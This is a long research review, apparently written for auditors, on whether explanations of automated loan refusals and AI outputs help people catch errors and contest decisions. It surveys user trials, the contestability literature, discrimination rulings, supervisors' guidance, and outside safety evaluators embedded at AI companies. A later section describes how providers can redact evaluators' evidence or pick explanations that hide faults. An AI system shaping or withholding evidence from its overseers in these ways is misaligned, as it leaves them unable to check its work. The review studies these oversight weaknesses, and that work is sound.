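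The data-centric letter's advantage may also have come partly from drawing attention to income, the fact the algorithm had neglected. Everyone could see the income in the applicant's profile, but only the data-centric letter repeated it next to the average for past applicants, £43,166. An income of £280,000 is hard to miss beside that figure. The other letters left income out when the algorithm had not used it. Drawing attention to income can't explain the harm from adding the rule, since the combined letter left income out too.

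The experiment was not designed to distinguish between these mechanisms. An auditor could test them by adding a fifth letter that shows both the rule and the unused data. If people still missed the ignored income, the confirmation hypothesis would be more plausible.

The credit rule was invented, which limits what the results show. The researchers built a small decision tree from real credit files to predict missed payments, and they counted a decision as wrong if it didn't match their own predictions. They don't claim that lenders decide this way. A participant who accepted the refusal of an applicant with a £280,000 income and a poor record was wrong by the experiment's standard, but a cautious lender might also have refused. Only the wrong-data case had an error that everyone would recognise.

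The study also used only one applicant for each type of error. With thousands of participants, the researchers could measure responses to each applicant very precisely, but people might have responded differently to another applicant whose income had been ignored. Adding participants doesn't solve this problem, so an auditor needs several cases of each type of error.

Every group received an explanation, so the experiment shows only how the four letters compare with each other. All four could be decision-relevant, or all could be worse than a refusal with no explanation. The experiment also had no placebo explanation, so it can't show whether the data-centric letter's content contributed to its 51 per cent result.

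### Earlier trials

In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's coefficients corrected its large errors less often. Research on credit decisions has since found a very similar result, with a much larger sample and a different kind of explanation.

Explanations do not always help doctors notice a model's errors. In a 2023 trial in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 points. When the predictions came with images showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, accuracy was still about 9 points lower than without AI, and the small improvement could be due to chance. Clinicians could have used the images to see that the model was relying on the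 wrong parts of the X-ray, but most did not.

Explanations have reduced overreliance in other experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked 731 people in five studies to solve mazes with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations that took as much work to check as solving the maze did not produce the same reduction.

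*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of such research, covering 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its main finding is about human-AI teams in general. On average, a person working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams tended to gain when the human was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better.

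That comparison is a demanding test. A handler who catches 60 per cent of errors with an explanation and 50 per cent without it has benefited, even if the system alone would have caught 70 per cent. The finding that explanations made no significant difference on average is more relevant to an auditor. But such an average can hide both helpful and harmful explanations, as the FCA's figures do within a single experiment.

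*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in the meta-analysis to look for such a pattern. It counts 74 of them, presumably because some reported several experiments. Explanations were associated with better team performance in studies where participants got feedback on whether their decisions were right, and with worse performance in studies where they didn't. The paper suggests that people need this feedback to learn when an explanation indicates a problem.

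The pattern is tentative because the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues counts against a simple version of it. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, yet explanations did not improve their accuracy. An auditor should give handlers in a trial the same kind of feedback they get at work. If the lender tells its handlers how later appeals end, the trial should give them similar information. If it doesn't, adding feedback would make the trial less like their actual work.

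### Trials with explanations written by language models

Language models can write a fluent argument for any conclusion, which might make their explanations either more useful or more misleading than a list of factors. Marusich and colleagues used GPT-4o to predict people's incomes and whether students would pass a course. Twenty-three per cent of people who saw deliberately persuasive explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 30 per cent of those who saw only its prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

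The clearest success comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, in which 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
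| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

People who read the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone. The gain in accuracy is large and statistically clear, but the results for wrong answers are based on 80 judgements per group, four from each of 20 people. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors, which may be a mistake. Even the best group corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers.

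The same research team found no such benefit with visual puzzles. People who read a language model's explanation corrected 16 per cent of its errors, against 38 per cent for those who saw the probabilities. With 20 people per group, the difference was not quite statistically significant. An explanation format that works for one task may not work for another, even when similar people use it.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to look at eight claims that an AI had labelled true or false, and to decide for each whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third read a placebo text that only restated the verdict and its certainty score. Everyone could easily check the underlying evidence by opening two documents in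 the same window.

| | Reasons for verdict | Reasons for uncertainty | Restated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The type of text didn't significantly affect how often people used the AI's verdicts, right or wrong. But people who received real explanations opened fewer of the documents and made decisions of about the same quality, so the explanations may have saved them some effort. People opened documents more often in this trial than in earlier experiments that offered links to outside sources, where only 10 to 28 per cent clicked them. Warren and colleagues attribute this partly to having the documents in the same window. Every group had the documents, so the trial doesn't show how much they improved decisions.

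Showing alternatives may help, though the evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against an answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's 37.7 per cent. People improved by 17 points on questions the model got right, which accounted for most of the gain, and by 5 points on those it got wrong, which could be chance. They were mainly copying correct answers, and because they saw the answers and explanations together, the trial can't show what the explanations added.

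Explanations can also give false reassurance about unusual inputs. Lukassen and colleagues altered past electricity figures so that winter weeks looked too low and summer weeks too high, then had a language model explain the resulting forecasts. Language models acting as reviewers flagged 30 per cent of these forecasts as unreliable without the explanations and only 15 per cent with them. The explanations described the altered figures accurately and made them sound sensible. They did no harm on normal data. Human reviewers may respond differently, but an auditor can copy the test by seeding a few files with values that no ordinary applicant would have.

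### What the helpful cases have in common

The maze experiments fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify an answer, and they suggest that the effort of verifying matters. Suppose that one in five refusals is wrong and that the lender values each correct reversal at an hour of a handler's time. Even if a search always finds any error, it is then worth at most 12 minutes per file. If a full search takes half an hour, a sensible handler won't do it. If a letter identifies the one entry that decided the case, and confirming that entry takes five minutes, the check becomes worthwhile.

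This account fits much of the evidence. A reader can check each step of a written argument about a logic question against the question. Checking a verbal description of a visual pattern is harder, and may take as long as solving the puzzle. In the FCA experiment, wrong data was already easy to find, so the letters could not help much. For errors of logic, the letters let people check only whether the lender had followed its own rule.

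Ease of checking doesn't fully explain how much an explanation helps. The expert explanations of the LSAT questions should also have been easy to check, but they helped much less than the language model's. The researchers took the expert explanations from an earlier study, so these may have differed from the model's in style or detail as well as in authorship.

A letter that makes one check easier can also make others less likely. If it mentions the missed payment, a handler will probably confirm that the payment is the applicant's and may stop there, missing the outdated credit limit. The auditor should therefore report results separately for errors in the entries the letter mentions and errors elsewhere in the file. If detection rises for the first kind and falls for the second, the lender could keep the letter and add a short list of other entries to check.

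The results should also include how long reviewers take per case. In a study by Chen and colleagues, tutors took about 6 seconds per case with the AI's verdict alone and more than 10 with written reasons, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. An explanation that nearly doubles reading time without helping reviewers find errors costs the lender money, even if it causes no errors.

### Do online volunteers resemble professional reviewers?

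Most of this evidence comes from people without relevant training. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of 22 studies used novices. Whether that matters depends on whose decisions the explanation is meant to improve.

Refused applicants are mostly laypeople, so the FCA's participants were a reasonable choice for testing letters to consumers. But participants had to look up missed payments in an invented profile, whereas a real applicant knows whether she missed one, so real applicants might find wrong data even more easily. They might also judge the lender's logic less fairly, since they have a reason to think that any refusal is wrong.

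Case handlers and auditors differ even more from the online workers. They know the forms, have seen typical errors and may have to justify each reversal to a manager. Training could make them better at resisting bad advice, and the tutors' results are some evidence that it does. Across all conditions, including the one without AI, the tutors gave the wrong answer in 66 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 74 per cent for the online workers.

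Yet the tutors were less accurate overall, at 71 per cent against 75, because they also rejected more of the AI's correct verdicts. Unaided, the two groups did about equally well. The tutors had limited experience, with an average age of 22, and greater expertise might have changed the result. But the clinicians in the *JAMA* trial had far more training and were still misled by a biased model, so professional status alone is no reason to assume that reviewers will catch errors.

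A trial with volunteers can still be a cheap, useful first stage. It can show which of several letters is confusing, or suggest that one makes a certain type of error harder to notice. The auditor can then test the most promising letter on professionals. She should not use the volunteers' detection rate to estimate the handlers' rate, because even the direction of an effect may change when readers already know the information in the letter.

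Realistic test conditions matter as much as realistic participants. Three of the five decisions in the FCA study were wrong, and the AI in the LSAT trial was wrong four times in ten. Handlers who encounter an error in one file out of twenty may search less carefully than participants who have just found two in a row. To measure performance under normal conditions, an auditor can plant errors in the handlers' ordinary work, with the lender's agreement and a safeguard that stops any invented decision from reaching a customer.

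If a lender has only 20 handlers, too few for separate groups, each can judge some cases with the explanation and others without it, in random order. If each judges 20 wrong refusals in each condition, the auditor has 400 judgements per condition, and comparing each handler with themselves removes most of the effect of some being more careful than others. With one wrong refusal in four files, each handler must judge 160 files, so the trial would take weeks. This design also has a carryover problem that separate groups avoid. A handler who learns from the explanations to check missed payments may keep doing so without them, which would make the explanations look less useful than they are. The auditor can look for this by having half the handlers complete all their cases without explanations first, and comparing their results with those of the handlers who started with explanations.

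## Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Trials measure how often an explanation helps case handlers find errors. A handler reviewing a complaint has to decide whether one particular refusal was wrong, and an explanation that helps on average may not be enough to decide that case.

### Contesting a decision or getting a better one later

The refused applicant at the invented lender can accept the refusal, pay off her cards and apply again, which researchers call recourse. Or she can contest the decision, which means showing that it was wrong so that the lender reverses it.

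Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse assumes cooperation between the applicant and the lender, with the applicant accepting the decision as sound and wanting advice. When she contests the decision, their interests diverge, and the lender may prefer that she not find the error. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, add that successful recourse changes both the decision and the applicant, who becomes likely to repay. An applicant who contests the decision says she would have repaid all along, so a successful challenge changes only the decision.

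An applicant usually needs one explanation to learn how to get a different decision and another to show that the decision was wrong. Suppose a lender refuses a loan to a woman who has used 60 per cent of her available credit. Telling her that she would have got the loan if she had used 10 per cent gives her a plan for next year, but it doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake. An explanation that she would have got the loan if she were a man could be strong evidence in a complaint, though it is useless as advice.

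### When an explanation clashes with intuition

Many people expect explanations to expose errors by revealing something absurd. In a well-known medical case, a model learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors could see that this was wrong. Patients with asthma had done better because they reached hospital sooner and received more intensive care.

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that when people move from describing a model to judging it, they usually rely on intuition without acknowledging it. Selbst and Barocas find this unsatisfactory because people value machine learning partly for finding patterns that defy intuition. Since a strange pattern may be real, Selbst and Barocas also want an account of how the developers built the model.

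Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German credit data. It refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make a loan safer, so something is wrong with the tree. It was right in only 68 per cent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. But none of this shows whether this applicant would have repaid the loan.

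### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two standards of correctness from the decision the lender actually makes:

- The normatively correct decision is to approve her if she would in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve her if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true chance of repayment for people with her file x, and τ is the lowest chance the lender accepts.
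- The actual decision is to approve her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the file as the lender recorded it, mistakes included.

Both standards measure a lender's decisions against the lender's own aims, so neither covers an applicant's complaint that τ is too strict. The standards can also conflict. If an applicant with a very poor file would have won the lottery and repaid the loan, refusing them was normatively wrong but epistemically correct.

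The paper then ranks what an applicant might establish, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What the applicant establishes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudged whether she would repay | Overlooked facts |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true file warranted a different decision | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
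| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about some file close to hers | A counterfactual or anchor that clashes with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some file close to hers | A LIME explanation that clashes with a correct intuition |

### Why a counterfactual leaves the question open

The proof for counterfactuals is short enough to follow at the invented lender. Take another applicant who earns €52,000 and otherwise has the same file as the first. She scores 104 − 30 − 30 + 15 = 59, and the lender tells her that €52,500 would have been enough. She replies that €500 cannot matter. Suppose she is right:

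1. Her file and the file with €500 more warrant the same decision.
2. The lender refuses one and approves the other.
3. So exactly one of those two decisions is wrong.
4. If both files warrant approval, the wrong decision is her refusal.
5. If both warrant refusal, the wrong decision is the approval at €52,500, and her refusal is correct.

Suppose the lender wants a chance of repayment above 90 per cent. She has been wronged if 92 per cent of people with either file repay, but not if 88 per cent do. The lender's explanation is the same in both cases, so the handler cannot use it to work out whether she was wronged.

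The paper builds a model of the second kind. It rates applicants at twice their true chance of repayment, with a cut-off of 50 per cent for loans. The model correctly refuses an applicant with a true chance of 20 per cent, whom it rates at 40 per cent, but wrongly approves a similar applicant with a true chance of 26 per cent, whom it rates at 52 per cent.

In practice the applicant's position is even weaker, because a handler does not have to accept step 1. If files €500 apart always warranted the same decision, a chain of such files would connect the poorest applicant to the richest, and everyone would warrant the same decision. Any lender with a cut-off must treat some nearly identical applicants differently, so the difference in treatment does not by itself show an error.

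LIME can reveal errors in a model's estimates without showing that a decision was wrong. Suppose it shows that extra income lowers an applicant's estimated chance of repayment, although income actually raises it. If LIME's simple model fits the lender's model closely enough, the lender's estimates must be wrong for this applicant or similar ones. But if the lender approves applicants whose estimated chance is above 50 per cent, an estimate of 80 per cent still leads to the right decision when the true chance is 60 per cent. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, adds that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model.

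An anchor states conditions under which a decision stays the same. It can conflict with a rule such as "anyone with large savings should be approved". Freiesleben and colleagues show that such a conflict proves only that the system decides some similar case wrongly, but their counterexample uses a person whom the rule doesn't cover. If the rule is correct and a refused applicant has large savings, her refusal is wrong. This follows from the rule and her savings, without the anchor, so the paper's broader point about explanations still holds.

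### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, where models that fit the data equally well disagree.

Suppose another formula predicts repayment as accurately as the lender's, but subtracts 10 points for a missed payment instead of 30, and 0.4 points per percentage point of credit use instead of 0.5. The original applicant would score 80 − 10 − 24 + 15 = 61 and get the loan. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that people in her position may have reason to question whether the decision was fair and objective.

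Now suppose the lender builds 100 models by the same process, varying only choices such as the random seed, and 70 refuse her while 30 approve. If her file warrants approval, 70 models are wrong about her. If it warrants refusal, 30 are. Either way, the process gets her case wrong at least 30 per cent of the time:

chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the share approving and the share refusing

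The smaller share is at most one half, so this bound cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It also describes the process rather than the decision she received. If her file warrants refusal, the lender's model was right and the 30 approving models were wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a paper on medical predictions, likewise separates whether a prediction is correct from whether an equally valid model would have made a different one. Disagreement is therefore a good reason for a person to assess the file, but a weak reason to reverse the refusal without that assessment.

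Many good models can exist without disagreeing about an applicant. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the important factor is how far the models' predictions overlap, and that disagreement may be much less severe than worst-case analysis suggests. A handler needs the figures for the applicant in question. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lists several measures, including the share of models that contradict a reference model and the range of probabilities they predict. If the cut-off is 90 per cent, a range of 89 to 91 indicates a borderline case, while a range of 40 to 95 means that the models disagree widely about her.

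The lender could hide disagreement by comparing only a few models. Even if the models split evenly on an applicant, two drawn at random will agree half the time, and the lender would then report no disagreement. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to draw the models at random from those that perform well, without regard to the applicant's file.

### Wrong data

An error in the applicant's file is the clearest ground for reversing a decision. If the missed payment belongs to somebody else, the applicant's correct score is 65, and the lender cannot defend the refusal without questioning its own formula.

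She can find such an error only if she sees the entry. People in the FCA's experiment were good at spotting errors in data they were shown, but applicants usually see only what they wrote on the form, not what the lender took from its own records or bought from an agency.

### Facts the model leaves out

A borrower's file can be accurate and still omit something decisive. For example, it may record a missed payment but not that she missed it because the lender's own system rejected her transfer. Freiesleben and colleagues compare such cases to that of a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts.

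One argument for using extra facts is a theorem that ideal models make no more wrong decisions, on average, when they use more evidence. If every mistake counts equally, this is guaranteed only when the cut-off is 50 per cent. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 90 per cent chance of repaying. It has 200 applicants, each with a 91 per cent chance, so it approves them all, and 18 default. If new evidence had divided them into 100 people with a 93 per cent chance and 100 with an 89 per cent chance, the lender would have approved the first group, 7 of whom would have defaulted, and refused the second, 89 of whom would have repaid. It would have made 96 mistakes instead of 18.

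The new decisions are still better by the lender's own standard. Its cut-off of 90 per cent implies that a default costs nine times as much as a lost customer. At that ratio, the total cost falls from 162 to 152, so there is still a case for considering extra facts.

Deciding how much a new fact should count is harder, because the lender has no model that includes it. The rejected transfer is an easy case because the handler can confirm it in the lender's records, ignore the missed payment and arrive at 65. If the applicant instead says that her sister would help with repayments, the handler has to use judgement.

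### Which faults counterfactuals reveal

Huang and Grote separate the evidence needed to trigger a review from the stronger evidence needed to overturn a decision, and they judge explanations by whether they can trigger a review. An explanation that proves only that the model makes an error on some similar case seems too weak even for that. Most models make errors somewhere, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, so a handler who reopened every case with such an explanation would reopen nearly all of them.

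Huang and Grote then consider three kinds of fault:

- **Discrimination.** Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, was rejected after personality tests. His case needed the counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had lowered the result and was irrelevant to the work.
- **A pattern that doesn't fit the person.** In an invented case, a model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan, presumably because vegans often lack iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" exposes the mistake, but only to someone who knows the medicine.
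- **Wrong data.** A bank refuses a mortgage because it recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual reveals this only if it happens to mention that ratio. Showing the applicant her record is simpler and catches every entry she can recognise as wrong.

A lender that selects the counterfactuals can leave out the damaging ones. Supplying them all requires many tests, because some characteristics matter only in combination, and ten suspect characteristics give 1,023 combinations.

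### Letting applicants submit their own queries

Huang and Grote therefore propose that applicants submit their own altered files, up to a limit. Applicants could then test the changes they suspect matter, and the lender could no longer choose which changes to report. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend such access, mainly so that applicants can test corrected data.

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) sets out a detailed procedure for testing a refusal. The person refused could request access within 30 days and submit 50 queries to the model version that made the decision. A standard set of 10 to 15 queries would cover protected characteristics, and the person could use the rest to test their own suspicions. A large change in the result would be grounds for an appeal, and the company would have to justify the change.

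Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among resolved cases, challengers who had access to evidence such as the system's outputs succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. Challengers with access succeeded 94 per cent of the time both when they had detailed explanations and when they had none. Stewart acknowledges that selection could account for much of the gap between challengers with and without access, because lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove. Stewart coded every case alone, and counted access as partial if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system. Winning cases probably contain such claims more often, whatever access the challengers had.

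Queries carry risks for the lender. Stewart's system would return scores, and at the invented lender five queries, one with the original file and one with a change to each input, would be enough to work out the whole formula. A limit of 50 queries protects a model with hundreds of interacting inputs much better. The lender could return only "approve" or "refuse", but then an applicant with 35 points would learn nothing from a correction worth 20. Huang and Grote also warn that queries might expose other people's data, and that better-off applicants could use what they learn to game the system.

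The applicant may not know what to ask, either. Behm knew about his illness but might not have connected it with a personality test. Huang and Grote suggest case workers who know the law and the model. This would add to the cost, and they leave open how much is acceptable.

### When the explanation reveals an unlawful factor

Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside, and a Finnish case shows why their negative result about counterfactuals doesn't extend to it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, Svea Ekonomi refused a man credit for building materials in 2015. His score depended on his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

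In 2018 a tribunal ruled that this was discrimination, banned the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the ban. It did not need to know whether the man would have repaid. The counterfactual showed a fault in his refusal, not in a decision about somebody with a similar file.

But the ruling didn't establish that the company should have given him credit. It had never looked at his income or finances, so without the unlawful factors it had little basis for deciding either way. A handler who finds an unlawful factor should set the refusal aside and have someone assess the applicant again.

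The company did not volunteer the counterfactual. It first told the man that its decision needed no justification, and the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year. In separate proceedings, the Data Protection Ombudsman told the company to give the man information about the logic of its automated decisions, as described in EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

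Comparing models' decisions may miss this kind of fault. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data, although gender influenced one model and income and tax history influenced the other. A handler who compared their decisions would find no disagreement, but could detect the difference between the models by changing the recorded gender and rerunning each one.

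### When many people complain

Pooled complaints can reveal a pattern that no single explanation would. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that checks complaints as they arrive, testing whether a group makes up a larger share of the complaints than of the people affected. In tests on mortgage decisions and reports of vaccine side effects, the method found groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the original data.

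Suppose recent immigrants make up 10 per cent of the people the lender refuses but 17.5 per cent of those who complain, which is 1.75 times their share of refusals. This might be only because they complain more readily. If they file at most 25 per cent more complaints per wrong refusal than average, their rate of wrong refusals is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If they file 75 per cent more, the complaints are not evidence of a higher rate.

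If one refusal in five is wrong overall, a ratio of 1.4 means that 28 per cent of refusals are wrong among recent immigrants. That justifies searching their files more carefully, and a regulator could use it to open an investigation. It doesn't justify reversing any one refusal, since 72 per cent would still be correct. So Freiesleben and colleagues' conclusion holds for the individual complaint, even where pooled complaints prove that the system treats a group badly.

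### What a complaint handler should request

The explanation is a reasonable place to start, but the handler needs other material to decide the complaint:

| Request | What it can show | What the handler can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry the system used, with its source and date | An entry is wrong | Correct it, rerun the system, and reverse the refusal if the result changes |
| Facts from the applicant that the system didn't consider | The score missed something important | Verify the facts and judge how far they change the chance of repayment |
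| Reruns with changes the applicant chooses, on the version that refused her | The result depended on an unlawful factor | Set the refusal aside and reassess her without that factor |
| The share of equally good models that would approve her, and how the lender chose them | The refusal was partly arbitrary | Have a person assess the file |
| Similar complaints, with each group's share of all refusals | Wrong refusals may be concentrated in one group | Search the file more carefully and report the pattern |
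| Records of how the lender chose and checked its inputs | Nobody checked whether a factor was lawful | Ask the lender to justify the factor |

The handler should ask early, because some of these records may not exist. The Finnish financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, reported in *Supervision release 8 April 2026* (2026) that some lenders had never checked their scoring criteria against equality law. Some also failed to keep their creditworthiness documents for as long as the loan lasted.

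## Getting access and keeping the provider from shaping the test

An auditor who wants to test a system's explanations needs the provider's model, records or staff. The provider therefore supplies most of the evidence about itself and can influence the result by choosing what to hand over.

### What each test needs

Many tests need only query access, the ability to submit cases and read the outputs. Others also need stored records or access to the model's internals.

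| Test | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Changing the inputs of a scoring model | Query access and the letters the lender sent |
| Cue tests and edited letters for a language model | Query access for thousands of runs, ideally with the model's full reasoning |
| Recomputing the principal reasons in a US notice | The model, the comparison averages and their dates |
| Measuring how often handlers depart from the score | Decision logs with the score, the final decision and the time spent |
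| Reopening an old refusal | The file as the system received it, the letter, and the model version that refused the applicant |
| A trial with case handlers | The handlers' time, real files, and the lender's help in running faulty files through its system |
| Tests of reasoning steps or internal activity | The ability to edit the model's reasoning and read its internal state |

Auditors can easily overlook old model versions. Suppose the invented lender truthfully writes to its applicant in March that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. In June it raises the penalty for credit use from 0.5 to 0.6 points per percentage point. An auditor who tests the letter in July by removing the missed payment on the new version gets a score of 80 − 36 + 15 = 59, one point short, and wrongly concludes that the letter was false.

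The auditor also needs the letter the lender sent. LIME makes random changes to a case, and a language model's output can vary from run to run, so an explanation regenerated for the audit may differ from the one the applicant read.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors are in a stronger position than most outside reviewers because they can usually demand records and send examiners into a bank, but their guidance on explanations is thin. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that by September 2025 only a few national authorities had issued guidelines on model risk, the risk of harm from relying on a faulty or misused model. They reviewed the guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly. The others implied it through duties such as documenting a model's assumptions and having people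 who did not build the model validate it.

US guidance from 2011 says staff who use a model should be able to question its assumptions when the outputs don't make sense. A 2021 handbook for examiners of national banks adds that someone must determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model is explainable enough for its use. The UK principles of 2023 treat poor explainability as one source of model complexity. Complexity raises a model's risk rating, which brings stricter checks, so the guidelines require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

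These guidelines mainly concern whether a bank understands its own models. According to the review, none explicitly covers the bank's responsibility to customers affected by a model's output. An examiner could follow them carefully without ever checking a refusal letter against the model.

Many firms also buy models that they cannot fully inspect. In a UK survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The US guidance lets banks rely more on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and watching the output. The stricter Emirati standards treat a bought model as unfit for use if the firm doesn't fully understand it. A lender can avoid some of this trouble if its contract with the supplier gives auditors query access.

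Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could allow a model that falls slightly short of the explainability standard if it performs clearly better than simpler ones. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, some run by third parties, and automatic stops for extreme situations. Supervisors would then depend even more on testing what the model does. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, has also consulted on how financial firms should use AI, but its proposals are not binding, according to CFOtech UK.

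### Outside assessors at AI companies

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies. These assessors examine safety risks, not letters to loan applicants, but the terms of their work show how much access a provider may grant voluntarily.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was receiving access similar to an employee's. The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

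This goes well beyond METR's earlier access. For a 2025 review, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a later review, described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it also read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report. In both reviews, METR tried to mark which conclusions rested on non-public evidence, and any auditor could do the same.

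OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

A provider's right to redact can keep readers from checking an evaluator's findings. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still use that evidence, but readers cannot judge how well it supports the estimate.

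Money is another source of influence. METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work, although it used free tokens. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will also work inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

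SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic announced the October terms a month after Gyges wrote, but a right to publish doesn't stop a company from revoking an auditor's authority. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, but an auditor without legal powers can get only part of that protection, through a contract that fixes how long access lasts and lets her publish the number of redactions and the reason for each.

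### When the provider and the reviewer want different things

Much research on explanations assumes that everyone involved wants the same thing. Developers looking for faults in their own model want the most informative explanation they can get. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call this a cooperative context in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A loan refusal is an adversarial context, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the lender. The lender gains most from an explanation that gives the applicant no grounds for a challenge.

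The lender can often find such an explanation without lying, because many explanations fit the same decision. It can combine changes to several inputs. For example, the applicant would also have got her loan with an income of €45,000 and credit use of 30 per cent, and the lender could produce endless combinations like this without mentioning the missed payment. Attribution methods add more choices, such as which method and which comparison group to use. With hundreds of inputs, the lender has far more explanations to choose from, and an outsider is unlikely to notice the selection. A provider can also make a harmful model's explanations look harmless.

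Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations produced after the fact are unsuitable for adversarial settings. They argue that a reviewer without access to the model can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision. In their view, a reviewer with access should test the decisions directly and doesn't need the explanation. If society will not give the provider any discretion, they see no alternative to requiring models that people can read.

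The argument is a strong reason not to rely on an explanation the provider has chosen, but a weaker reason not to test one. A letter that names a wrong entry can still save a case handler time, and because the law requires lenders to send explanations, someone has to check whether they are true.

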